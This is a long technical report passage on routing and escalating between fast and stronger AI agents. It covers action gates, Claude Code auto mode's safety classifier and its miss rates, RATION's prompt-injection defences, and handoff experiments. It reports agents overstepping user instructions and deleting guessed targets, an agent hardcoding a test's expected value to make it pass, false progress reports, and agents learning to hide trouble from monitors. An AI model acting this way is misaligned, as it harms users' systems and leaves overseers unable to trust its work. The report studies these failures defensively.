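| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | About +7 points |
| Reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
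| Stronger prompt | Haiku, coding | About +7.5 points |
| Stronger prompt | Haiku, web research | About −4 points |
| Stronger prompt | Opus, tasks where it had asked too seldom | About +7 to +10 points |
| Stronger prompt | Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly zero |

Getting a model to ask was easy. After the reminder, Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts and Sonnet in 74%, but only Haiku did better as a result. Timing is one reason. On tasks where the executor would normally have first called the advisor on turn 7 or later, a reminder on turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The early call comes before the executor has gathered much information, and it can replace a more useful call later.

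Required steps can also waste money. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, warns that newer models tend to take instructions such as "verify twice" literally. In a customer-support test, that instruction made Opus 5 repeat the order lookup on every refund. Martin is discussing models that check their own work, and he doesn't mention the advisor. His warning is a good reason not to require a consultation before every step, but only a weak argument against requiring one before the few steps that could cause serious harm.

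Kumar and colleagues' agent provides some evidence that a compulsory check can work where a voluntary one fails. Before the agent started a task, a separate stage had to decide whether the task was possible. This stage could read files, inspect windows and search the web, but it couldn't change anything. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, ran both this stage and the execution, but it never reported failure during execution.

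The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first stage had already removed most of the impossible tasks, leaving the harder ones for the agent to recognise. Deciding that a task can't be done is also different from noticing one's own mistake. Still, the model's answers were more useful when it had to give them before acting and had tools to look for evidence. In a similar stage before a deletion, a model could look for a snapshot and check which services still use the volume.

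There is less evidence about training. *AgentCollab* suggests that weaker instruction-following helps explain why WebSailor reported false progress more often than DeepDiver, so better-trained models may give more honest reports. But the two agents also had different search systems. Kumar and colleagues warn that developers should never train an agent against the monitor that watches it, because the agent may learn to hide the signs of trouble. Similarly, a model penalised in training for every call to the advisor might learn to sound confident instead of becoming more reliable.

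Anthropic's measurements are also limited to how many more tasks the agent completes. They don't cover how many harmful actions the advisor stops, which matters most for high-stakes steps. A prompt could raise the success rate by seven points without changing how often the agent deletes the wrong thing.

A rule in a prompt also doesn't guarantee a consultation. According to Anthropic, if the advisor is overloaded or a call exceeds the rate limit, the executor receives an error and continues without advice. On some older models, a developer can force a call through an API setting, but recent executors such as Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reject that setting. To guarantee a consultation before every deletion, the developer has to make the surrounding software hold the command until the advice arrives. The software then has to recognise a delete command, which is much easier than recognising that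 the model has chosen the wrong volume.

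## Judging an action's stakes before it runs

Software can hold a delete command without any sign of trouble from the model that wrote it. A tool call is only text until the surrounding program executes it, so the program can pause there and examine what the action would do. The sequence has four steps:

1. The fast model proposes an action, such as deleting a storage volume.
2. The program holds the action instead of executing it.
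3. A fixed rule or a classifier judges whether anyone could undo the action (reversibility), how many files, systems or people it would affect (reach), and whether the user asked for it (authorisation).
4. The action runs, goes to a model for reconsideration, or waits for a person.

Reversibility and reach determine the loss L in the escalation rule. Authorisation is evidence about the failure probability, because an agent that chooses its own target is more likely to act on the wrong one than an agent given a target by the user. The deletion in the cloud-storage task rates poorly on all three criteria because no snapshot exists, several services may depend on the records, and the user asked only for more space.

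The reason for holding an action should also determine where it is sent next. If the fast model may have misread the log, a stronger model can help. If it is unclear what the user wanted, only the user can settle it. If it is unclear whether a copy exists, querying the cloud provider takes less effort and is more reliable than asking the stronger model or the user.

### Fixed lists and classifiers

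The simplest gate is a list of tools that may run unchecked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a list, used in a mode that replaces Claude Code's approval prompts with automatic checks. Tools that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project do too, because version control can restore the files. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands.

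Checking an action against a list of tool names takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same tool. It works well when the name is enough to tell what the tool can do. A file reader can't delete a volume, but a shell can either display volumes or erase them all, so the list has to flag every shell command or none.

Users also loosen their lists as they tire of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in June 2026 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Auto mode ignores those rules while it is on.

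A list of dangerous commands is more precise than a list of tools, but the stakes still depend on the arguments and the environment:

| Proposed action | What determines the stakes | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch volume | Whether the agent created it for this task | Earlier steps |
| Delete a customer volume that has a snapshot | Whether the snapshot is recent and complete | The cloud provider's records |
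| Delete the volume with the only copy of the data | Whether any snapshot exists | The cloud provider's records |
| Run a script called cleanup.py | Whether the script deletes anything | The step that wrote the script |

The first three commands differ only in the volume's identifier. A rule that matches the delete command holds all three, which is safe but interrupts the agent needlessly over the scratch volume. The rule also misses the script.

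Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real effect, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script contains. The classifier still has to be told whether a snapshot exists.

Anthropic has started to supply such facts for code. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes code. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Across Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. For the deletion, an equivalent program would look up the volume's snapshots and attach the result to the held command.

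Permissions are a cruder protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, since an agent without permission to delete volumes can't delete the wrong one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto, a payroll company, sends agents' tool traffic through a proxy that limits what they can do before the auto-mode classifier evaluates any action.

### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

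Auto mode's classifier is itself a small cascade, but it escalates the judgment of an action rather than the writing of it. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single token to block or allow the action. If the filter blocks the action, the classifier rereads the same text and reasons before deciding. Rereading takes little compute because nearly all of the text is already cached.

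Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

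The reasoning stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20, but it also accounts for more than half of the missed oversteps. It reviews only actions that the filter has blocked, so it can clear them but can't catch any that the filter let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better prompts but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

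Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the stakes. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 in lost time and a dangerous action costs $20,000, as the wrong deletion does. The second stage saves about 8 cents per harmless action and adds about $2,080 of expected loss per dangerous one, so it loses money overall if more than about one action in 26,000 is that dangerous. If a dangerous action costs only $20, the break-even point is about one in 27. A gate that treats both kinds of action alike has the same flaw as a router with a single threshold.

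Anthropic has partly moved away from uniform treatment. Sending code or secrets to an outsider is now in a category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for it. Developers can also add categories of their own. A company could add volume deletion, but its staff would then have to delete volumes themselves or leave auto mode.

The classifier never reads the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier with a claim such as "this volume is unused", and the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching oversteps. Removing the user's messages along with the prose and results made it miss even fewer oversteps, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

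In the cloud-storage task, the classifier would therefore receive the request for more space and the commands to list volumes, open a log, and delete a volume, but not the log's contents. It might still block the deletion, because the user never named the volume. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks that action because the agent guessed the target. This check works without establishing whether the guess was right, so it's useful against a fast model that is confidently wrong.

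### Where a held action goes

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Letting the agent try another approach limits how much a false alarm disrupts the work, which matters in long runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 100 harmless actions have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

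A second attempt by the same model works best when the agent has overreached and a safer approach exists. It is less promising when the agent has misread something, because the misreading is still in its context. An agent that wrongly believes a volume is unused may look for another way to delete it. A stronger model should be most useful in these cases, but auto mode doesn't send the actions it holds to one, and its error rates don't measure how well that would work.

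People are not a dependable last check either. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers who were working on coding tasks when one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

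The study also shows that a routine human check would add little to the classifier. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six of those, about 5%. People may do better when a request is rare and requires thought. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So a person who receives one held deletion, along with the volume's size, owner and snapshot history, is more likely to catch the error than someone who approves commands all day. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

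Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic graded sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, on a scale from 0 for a fully reversible local change to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Level 7 covers actions such as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been working on different tasks.

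### Risk that builds up over a run

A gate that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful run. Restarting a service once is usually harmless, but an agent that keeps restarting it can keep it offline. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that also keeps running totals. They built it mainly to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

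Before a task starts, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email or a maximum payment, and assigns the task to a category. RATION then uses past runs in that category to list the permitted tools and set separate thresholds for tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within.

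During the task, an ordinary program checks every proposed call before it runs. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would take one of the three quantities over its threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the same agent to reconsider, and multiplies that threshold by 1.5. A threshold of eight data-changing calls rises to 12, then 18. The thresholds can make the agent reconsider several times, but they never block it permanently.

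On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs with no defence and 1.4% with RATION. Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time:

| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| + explicit limits on running totals | 9.1% | 65.0% |
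| + list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| + behavioural thresholds | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Most of the protection came from limits the user had stated. The behavioural thresholds helped on AgentDyn, though completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3% when the researchers added them. The change in the last column is well within the margin of error. On a set of telecom tasks, the thresholds left the attack rate at 6.4%.

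RATION also did well when nobody was attacking the agent. In one test, a web address the user had named returned a "not found" error. Undefended agents then behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses that nobody had asked for, compared with 0% for agents using RATION. Running totals suit this sort of failure because the agent goes too far through a series of small steps.

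RATION's call counts and explicit limits don't suit a single deletion. RATION counts deleting the customer records as one data-changing call, the same as saving a text file, so the deletion passes unless the agent has already made an unusual number of such calls. An explicit limit would catch the deletion only if the user had named a different volume, but the request "Free up some space" contains no target for the model to extract.

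Developers can define other quantities, and the paper suggests sending some violations to the user for confirmation. For a cloud account, a developer could usefully track the amount of data deleted without a snapshot, with a threshold of zero, so that the rule measures stakes rather than unusual activity. Multiplying zero by 1.5 leaves it at zero, so the program would keep holding the deletion until someone approved it or changed the rule.

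### Scoring the request before an action exists

Commercial routers mostly choose a model before it has proposed an action. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released one in September 2026 as part of its gateway for AI traffic. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router's classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

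The stakes score may have little effect on which model is chosen, however, unless high stakes can override the cost saving. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) presents the choice of model as a balance between expected quality and token cost. A router that weighed only those two would still send the delete command to a small model, because the command is easy to write.

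The stakes are also harder to judge because a router chooses the model before the action is written. When an agent is about to delete a volume, the latest request to the gateway contains the log the agent has just read, but not the delete command, which the chosen model will write in reply. The router has to predict the deletion, while a gate on the action can read the command itself. Routing first avoids paying for a proposal that is then discarded, and a developer can use both.

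InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten percentage points lower. If Opus costs $0.60 per task, the router saves $0.40, and Opus is the better choice once a failed task costs more than $4. That comparison counts every failure equally, so it doesn't show whether the stakes score sends the right requests to the stronger model.

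OpenAI has also used stakes to choose a model. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A message from a person in crisis may be short and easy to answer, so routing by difficulty alone could leave it with the fast model. The method suits chat better than agents, because danger in chat often shows in the user's words, while a risky agent task can start with a request as ordinary as tidying up a cloud account.

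### When the router reads too little

InfoQ notes that practitioners have questioned how to keep track of stakes over a long agent session. Part of the problem is that many routers read only a small piece of the conversation. Suppose an agent finds a large unattached volume and asks whether to delete it, and the user replies, "Yes, go ahead." A router that reads only this reply picks the cheapest model because the words look harmless, even though they approve a deletion.

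In *Auto Router v1.97*, Lo measured how reading earlier messages affects a router's choice of model tier. He did this for LiteLLM, which sells the router he tested. He used 36 short replies that make sense only in light of earlier messages, and compared the router's choices with reference labels. The router matched the label 14% of the time when its classifier read only the latest message, 47% when it also read one earlier turn, and 78% when it read two. Further turns made no difference. On a wider set of short replies, reading more also raised the estimated cost from $2.87 to about $6.50 per 1,000 requests, because fewer replies went to the cheapest model.

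Lo acknowledges that the labels favour this result, because they are based on the assumption that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves. The labels also measure difficulty, not stakes. The router's default settings leave out tool output and the agent's own messages, so in the cloud-storage example the classifier would receive the request for more space and the user's "yes", but not the question about the volume, and even three turns of context would not mention a deletion.

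Adding the agent's messages didn't help in another test by LiteLLM. The company ran its router on 21 shell tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it chose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. This is a vendor's measurement of its own product.

| What the classifier read | Classifier | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | GPT-4o mini | 14 of 21 | $12.86 |
| Last three user messages | GPT-4o mini | 16 of 21 | $18.58 |
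| Last six messages, including the agent's | GPT-4o mini | 13 of 21 | $17.23 |
| Latest message | GPT-5.4 mini | 16 of 21 | $14.34 |
| No router, Opus 5 throughout | None | 16 of 21 | $19.74 |

LiteLLM concludes that improving the classifier is more worthwhile than giving it more context. The costs support this more strongly than the scores do, since a difference of two or three tasks out of 21 could easily be chance. According to LiteLLM, the result with six messages was poor because long replies and tool output look complex without adding anything about what the user wants. The benchmark counts completed tasks, so it can't show whether extra context helps a router recognise a dangerous action.

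Claude Code's auto mode has a related weakness. If the agent asks for approval in ordinary prose, the classifier sees the user's "Yes, go ahead" but not the question, so it has evidence that the user consented but not of what they consented to. Restoring all of the agent's prose would let the agent try to persuade the classifier. It would be safer for the program to display the exact command and record the user's answer with it, so that the approval covers only that command.

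Other vendors adjust the score instead of reading more text. Maxim AI blends the score of the latest message with the scores of up to ten earlier ones. The latest message normally counts for 60% of the blend, but a short reply such as "do it" counts for only 35%. If the reply scores 0.1 and the history 0.8, the lower weight raises the blended score from 0.38 to about 0.56. TrueFoundry lets a conversation move up to a stronger model but not back down, so a short reply can't undo an earlier escalation.

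Both methods work when an earlier message looked difficult, but none did in the cloud-storage task. If the original request scored 0.2 and the approval 0.1, a weighted average of the two can't exceed 0.2. The conversation also can't stay on a higher tier, because it never moved to one.

The deletion may not get a score at all. An agent can make dozens of model calls between user messages, and LiteLLM has a setting that classifies only new user requests, not the calls in between. This saves money on classification, but if the agent deletes the volume without asking, the call that proposes the deletion isn't classified. A stakes check has to run whenever the agent proposes an action that changes something.

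## What the handoff carries over and what it loses

After an escalation, the stronger model takes over a task that another model started, and the software determines how much of the history it gets. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models did worst on software tasks when they inherited the whole transcript.

### Four kinds of handoff

| Handoff | What the stronger model receives | What it may do | How control returns |
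|---|---|---|---|
| One step | The history up to that step | Write one action | Automatically, at the next step |
| Bounded takeover | The recent history | Use the agent's tools for several steps | When it reports progress or reaches a limit |
| Permanent switch | The history, a summary, or only the task | Use the agent's tools until the task ends | It doesn't |
| Advice | The full transcript, as quoted text | Write a recommendation, without tools | The fast model never gives it up |

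*EdgeWise* hands over single steps, *AgentCollab* uses bounded takeovers, Switchyard's latch makes the switch permanent, and Anthropic's advisor tool only gives advice.

Handing the stronger model a single step may not be enough when that step is dangerous. Suppose a gate holds the command to delete the storage volume and asks the stronger model for the next action. A careful model would first look for a snapshot. That uses up its one step, so the fast model reads the result and decides whether to delete. The stronger model makes that decision only if the gate also holds the second delete command.

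A temporary takeover can last for most of a task. In Wei and colleagues' computer-use cascade, the fast model can resume as soon as the signs of trouble stop. When the cascade paired EvoCUA-8B with the larger Kimi K2.5, it called Kimi K2.5 in 48% of tasks. Kimi K2.5 produced 40.5% of all steps, so it probably produced most of the steps in the tasks where it was called.

*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) compares switching permanently from a small model to a large one with getting the large model's help for single steps. The tests used 274 ALFWorld household tasks and Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The permanent-switch router adds up signs of trouble, such as uncertainty and invalid actions, and switches when the total is high enough. It solved 159 tasks, while a router that delegated one action at a time solved 110 with almost the same number of calls, weighted by model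 size. The small model alone solved 48 and the large one 163.

One run shows how a permanent switch can help. The small model was supposed to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The large model took over after the ninth action and finished the task in six more. If it had helped for only one action, the small model might have gone back to its loop. But the two routers also called the large model at different points, so the 49-task difference doesn't come only from how long it stayed in control. A more capable fast model would also have less need for a permanent replacement.

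With advice, the fast model (the executor) chooses only when to call the advisor. According to Anthropic, the server then sends the advisor the system prompt, the tool definitions, all earlier turns and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The call can't contain a question, but the executor can ask one in its ordinary text just before the call. The suggested prompt relies on this when it tells the executor to point out conflicts between the advice and its own evidence. The advisor has no tools, so it can't look for a snapshot itself and can only tell the executor to look.

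### Missing reasoning, instructions and images

The server drops the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice to the executor, according to Anthropic's documentation. A typical call produces 1,400–1,800 tokens, of which 400–700 are advice, so the executor gets about a third of what the advisor wrote. If the advisor considered whether the volume belonged to a renamed service and decided that it didn't, the advice may not mention that possibility. The executor's reasoning seems to reach the advisor, because clearing the executor's old thinking changes the transcript the advisor reads, according to an earlier version of the documentation.

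With some advisors, including Opus 5, the API returns the advice encrypted, so the developer can't read it. Anthropic's server decrypts it for the executor. A developer investigating a wrong deletion would know that the executor had consulted the advisor, but not what the advisor recommended. Opus 4.8 returns its advice as plain text, which makes it a better choice if someone may have to audit the decision.

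Some providers hide a model's reasoning altogether. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) leave the reasoning out when they hand a task from such a model to another. They interrupted stronger models 30% of the way through 113 long software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and let Qwen3.8-27B finish. After Kimi K3, which shows its reasoning, Qwen solved 69.9% of tasks with the history in its context and 56.6% with the history in a log file. After GPT-5.6 Sol, which hides its full reasoning, Qwen solved 54.9% and 56.6%, respectively. The missing reasoning may explain why having the history in context didn't help after GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models differ in other ways too.

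A summary can lose instructions that the user adds partway through a task. Ganz and colleagues asked a model to summarise "what the agent did" so that a different agent could continue. The system prompt and the original task stayed word for word, and the summary replaced everything else. A limit in the original task would therefore survive, but one added later would be lost unless the summary included it. Suppose that, ten steps into the cloud-storage task, the user writes, "Leave anything tagged finance alone." A summary might read, "Found a large unattached volume and checked its log. Next step: delete it." That is accurate, but it omits the user's instruction, so the stronger model could delete the volume even if it is tagged finance.

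The summaries didn't lower success rates in that experiment. But the benchmark gives its requirements at the start and measures only whether the code works, so it can't test whether summaries preserve limits on the agent's authority. A developer can avoid losing those limits in a summary by copying the user's messages into the handoff unedited. Having a program enforce the limits, as RATION does, is safer still because enforcement then doesn't depend on what is in either model's context.

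A fixed length limit can cause the same loss. In ALFWorld, Lei and Huang give the stronger model the task, the current observation, the permitted actions and up to 4,000 characters (about 700 words) of history. That is enough for a task like moving a ladle, but a long access log would not fit.

The handoff can also drop images. Wei and colleagues' milestone check includes only two screenshots, so the stronger model has to rely on the fast model's written reasons and actions for everything between them. If the fast model wrote that it had selected one volume but clicked on the row below, the two screenshots may not include the one that would expose the mistake. A text-only model can't read screenshots, so a text-only fast model can't take back control in an agent that works from them. LiteLLM has a setting that sends requests containing images to a model that can read them, but it is off by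 default.

### Formats and context windows

Models also use different formats for tool calls. To let the larger model continue directly, Wei and colleagues rewrite the fast model's recent history in the larger model's response format. This prevents formatting errors but makes the fast model's decisions look like the larger model's own earlier turns. The advisor tool instead quotes the transcript under a separate system prompt, so the advisor reads it as another model's work.

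Telling the second model about the switch does little to correct that impression. Ganz and colleagues normally passed on the transcript without saying that the model had changed. When they added a message that a different model had done the earlier work, a Claude pair's success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

Long transcripts may not fit the receiving model. Many small models can't accept even an easy question if it arrives 300,000 tokens into a session. LiteLLM's router estimates the size of the whole prompt before sending it and chooses the cheapest model that can hold it. In a cascade, a temporary takeover can become permanent if the transcript outgrows the fast model's context window while the stronger model is working. A consultation with Anthropic's advisor also fails if the transcript is too long for the advisor.

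### What a complete transcript can't repair

Even with a complete transcript, the stronger model may start with files or systems that the fast model has already damaged, and it may rely on the fast model's mistaken account of them.

Ganz and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, tested handoffs in 58,000 runs on 500 real software issues. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. They switched models at seven points and compared only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch. The earliest point was the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had ended. The stronger model always inherited the edited files, along with the full transcript, a summary or no transcript. The table gives the success rate, then the cost per task, averaged over the switch points.

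| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 60.7% / $0.40 | 58.7% / $0.06 |
| Files and full transcript | 69.2% / $1.61 | 67.5% / $0.36 |
| Files and summary by the fast model | 71.8% / $0.75 | 68.8% / $0.27 |
| Files and summary by the stronger model | 69.6% / $0.98 | 68.8% / $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4% / $0.81 | 79.7% / $0.50 |
| Restart from the original files | 79.2% / $0.90 | 83.7% / $0.51 |
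| Stronger model alone | 79.2% / $0.72 | 83.7% / $0.47 |

The restart figures combine existing runs. They add the cost of the abandoned attempt to the cost of the stronger model working alone, and use the stronger model's result. For the Claude pair, discarding the fast model's work was cheaper and more successful than continuing it with the full transcript.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much each problem matters. Opus solved 10 percentage points fewer tasks with the full transcript than after a restart. Removing the transcript recovered 3.2 of those points, and restoring the original files recovered the other 6.8. For the GPT pair, the gap was 16.2 points. Removing the transcript recovered 12.2, and restoring the files recovered 4.0. The altered files therefore did more harm in the pair with Opus, while the mistaken account did more in the GPT pair. The split is approximate,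 because each configuration ran only once per task and unfinished edits can confuse a model without being wrong.

A restart is possible only when the developer can restore the original state. If a volume has been deleted and no copy exists, the developer can't restore it, whatever the handoff format.

Experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues support this. When Qwen3.8-27B started a DeepSWE task and Kimi K3 took over 30% of the way through with the full history in its context, the pair solved 47.8% of tasks at $7.77 per task. Kimi alone solved 73.5% at $4.73. Putting the history in a log file, which Kimi could search for facts without rereading every mistake, raised the pair's success rate to 62.0% and cut the cost to $4.45.

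Inherited work can be useful. On shorter command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 89.9% with a log file from Qwen and 87.6% alone, and it cost slightly less with the log. When Ganz and colleagues repeated their test with the GPT pair on 200 web-research questions, escalation with the full transcript recovered 96% of the stronger model's advantage, though it cost more than using that model from the start. Web searches don't damage anything, and a page the fast model found is still useful even if that model misinterpreted it.

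Text written by one model can affect how well another performs, even on a single reply. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model handle the early turns of a conversation and another write only the last. Depending on the pair, switching changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by −8 to +13 percentage points compared with not switching. Two traits accounted for about 70% of the variation: how strongly a model's text influences its successor, and how easily the successor is influenced. A developer could therefore estimate the risk for a new pair from earlier tests of each model.

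Giving the stronger model less history also creates extra work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses its title for the work a successor repeats when it receives too little information, such as inspecting the same files or rerunning a test. In the GPT pair, runs averaged 25 steps with only the files and 17 with the full transcript. In the cloud account example, repeating work might be worthwhile, because a stronger model that opens the access log itself may catch a misreading that it would have accepted from the fast model's report. It should receive the user's instructions and a list of the changes made so far, then check the important facts for itself.

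### The return trip

If the stronger model gives control back, the fast model has to continue work that it may not fully understand. Removing the history hurts the weaker model in this case, although it helps a stronger one. Ganz and colleagues tested this by starting tasks with the stronger model. Haiku completed 65.6% of tasks when it inherited Opus's files and full transcript, but 60.9% with only the files. Luna, taking over from Sol, completed 81.0% with the transcript and 75.4% without it. The fast models needed 1.6 to 2 times as many further steps with only the files as with a summary.

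A cascade that hands over in both directions should use a different handoff format for each. If a developer wants a single format, a summary written by the outgoing model is a reasonable choice for the Claude pair, where it worked well in both directions. The GPT pair solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks when the weaker model handed the stronger one a summary than when it passed on only the files.

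The timing of the return also matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise when a weaker model can finish the task. This detector checks that a substantial piece of work exists, that running or inspecting it has given useful feedback, and that the remaining work is narrow. With the detector, Kimi K3 and Qwen together solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks, compared with 73.5% for Kimi alone, and cost 73% less, counting the locally run Qwen model as free. Ten of the 22 combinations of models and benchmarks lost at least 5% of the stronger model's accuracy.

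Asking the stronger model to decide when to hand back control was unreliable. When the researchers described the same conditions in a prompt, Kimi never returned control, GLM-5.3 did so in 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. A cascade designed to return control to the fast model needs a limit or a separate detector.

Fast models can often carry out a clear plan. Mane found that an open model with 27 billion parameters applied a change he had already written down almost as well as a frontier model, but it was poor at checking its own work. When he set a task whose honest result was a failing test, the agent made the test pass in 10 of 13 configurations by hardcoding the expected value. So a plan such as "delete the volume once the snapshot is complete" is risky if the fast model also judges whether the snapshot is complete. The software should check that condition before releasing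 the command.

Advice raises a similar problem. In its suggested prompt, Anthropic tells the executor to give the advice serious weight, but to adapt if a recommended step fails or a primary source contradicts the advice. This is sensible for most work, since the executor has tools and the advisor doesn't. It doesn't help if the advisor recommends deleting the wrong volume, because the command succeeds and the executor may see nothing that contradicts the advice.

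These experiments switch models only once. A cascade may switch back and forth between the fast and stronger models several times, so the fast model also inherits its own earlier mistakes. Ganz and colleagues leave repeated handoffs to future work. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared their single handoff with MTRouter, which chooses a model at every turn. With Kimi and Qwen on DeepSWE, MTRouter solved 66.4% of tasks at $4.37 each, while the single handoff solved 72.6% at $1.28. This suggests that each switch needs a good reason, though one router's poor result doesn't rule out frequent switching.

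### Paying to read the transcript again

A prompt cache holds one model's processing of an exact stretch of text, so a different model has to process the transcript from the beginning. Suppose the stronger model costs $5 per million tokens for new text and $0.50 for cached text. If it takes over after 60,000 tokens, reading the transcript on its first call costs $0.30. If it had been running from the start, nearly all of that text would be in its cache and reading it would cost about $0.03. Escalating a single step adds the full $0.30 to the cost of one action, while a longer takeover spreads it over several.

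When the fast model resumes, it may still have its old text in a cache, but it has to process the stronger model's turns for the first time. If the handoff rewrote the earlier history, or the cache has expired, the model has to process everything again.

Caching can also cost more than it saves. A developer using Anthropic's advisor tool can cache the advisor's copy of the transcript, but storing the text costs extra, and Anthropic says caching pays off only from about the third call in a conversation. According to the earlier documentation, clearing the executor's old thinking changes the text and causes cache misses, which raise the cost but don't affect the advice.

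LiteLLM's figures give a rough idea of how switching models affects the cache. Lo's *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2* compares two versions of the company's router on 21 command-line tasks. The old version switched models more often and read 82% of its input tokens from the cache, compared with 87% for the new one, so it processed 18% of its input as new text instead of 13%. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, the old version's average input token costs about 20% more.

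These are a vendor's figures from one run of each version. The routers also chose different models, so the cache explains only part of the difference in cost. The old version sent 16% of its turns to Claude Opus 5, and those turns made up 55% of its bill.

Continuing can use fewer tokens than restarting, but more when tokens are weighted by model size. On ALFWorld, the permanent switch tested by Lei and Huang used an average of 40,701 tokens per task, compared with 48,455 for a router that restarted with the stronger model. With weighting, the permanent switch used 2.5% more.

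For reviews, Mane suggests showing the stronger model only the proposed change and the specification, since a code change is much shorter than the session that produced it. That works when the change contains most of the evidence. For a delete command, the reviewer also needs the relevant log entries and the volume's snapshot history, because the command itself doesn't contain most of the evidence.

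### Staying with one model

A cascade can avoid many of these losses by keeping the same model and turning on its reasoning mode for selected steps. The model then continues its own transcript, with the same tools, format and context window. It may also keep its cached text, depending on how the provider handles the change of mode.

More reasoning doesn't give the model new evidence. The model might correct a date it misread in the access log, but it may also reason carefully from that mistake, which is still in the transcript.

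Tests suggest that raising the reasoning level for a whole run can bring only a modest gain. On DeepSWE, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna solved 56.6% of tasks at its second-highest level, for $0.21 each, and 60.2% at its highest, for $0.40 each. The larger Sol solved 68.1%, at $5.32 each. The best score for any single model was 75.2%, from Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest level, so the highest level isn't always the best. Turning reasoning on for only a few steps might work differently.

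Another option is to keep two copies of the same model at different numerical precision. A copy with weights stored in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16 takes less computing power to run but is less reliable. In *Dynamic Mix Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a router that chooses between the two copies at every step.

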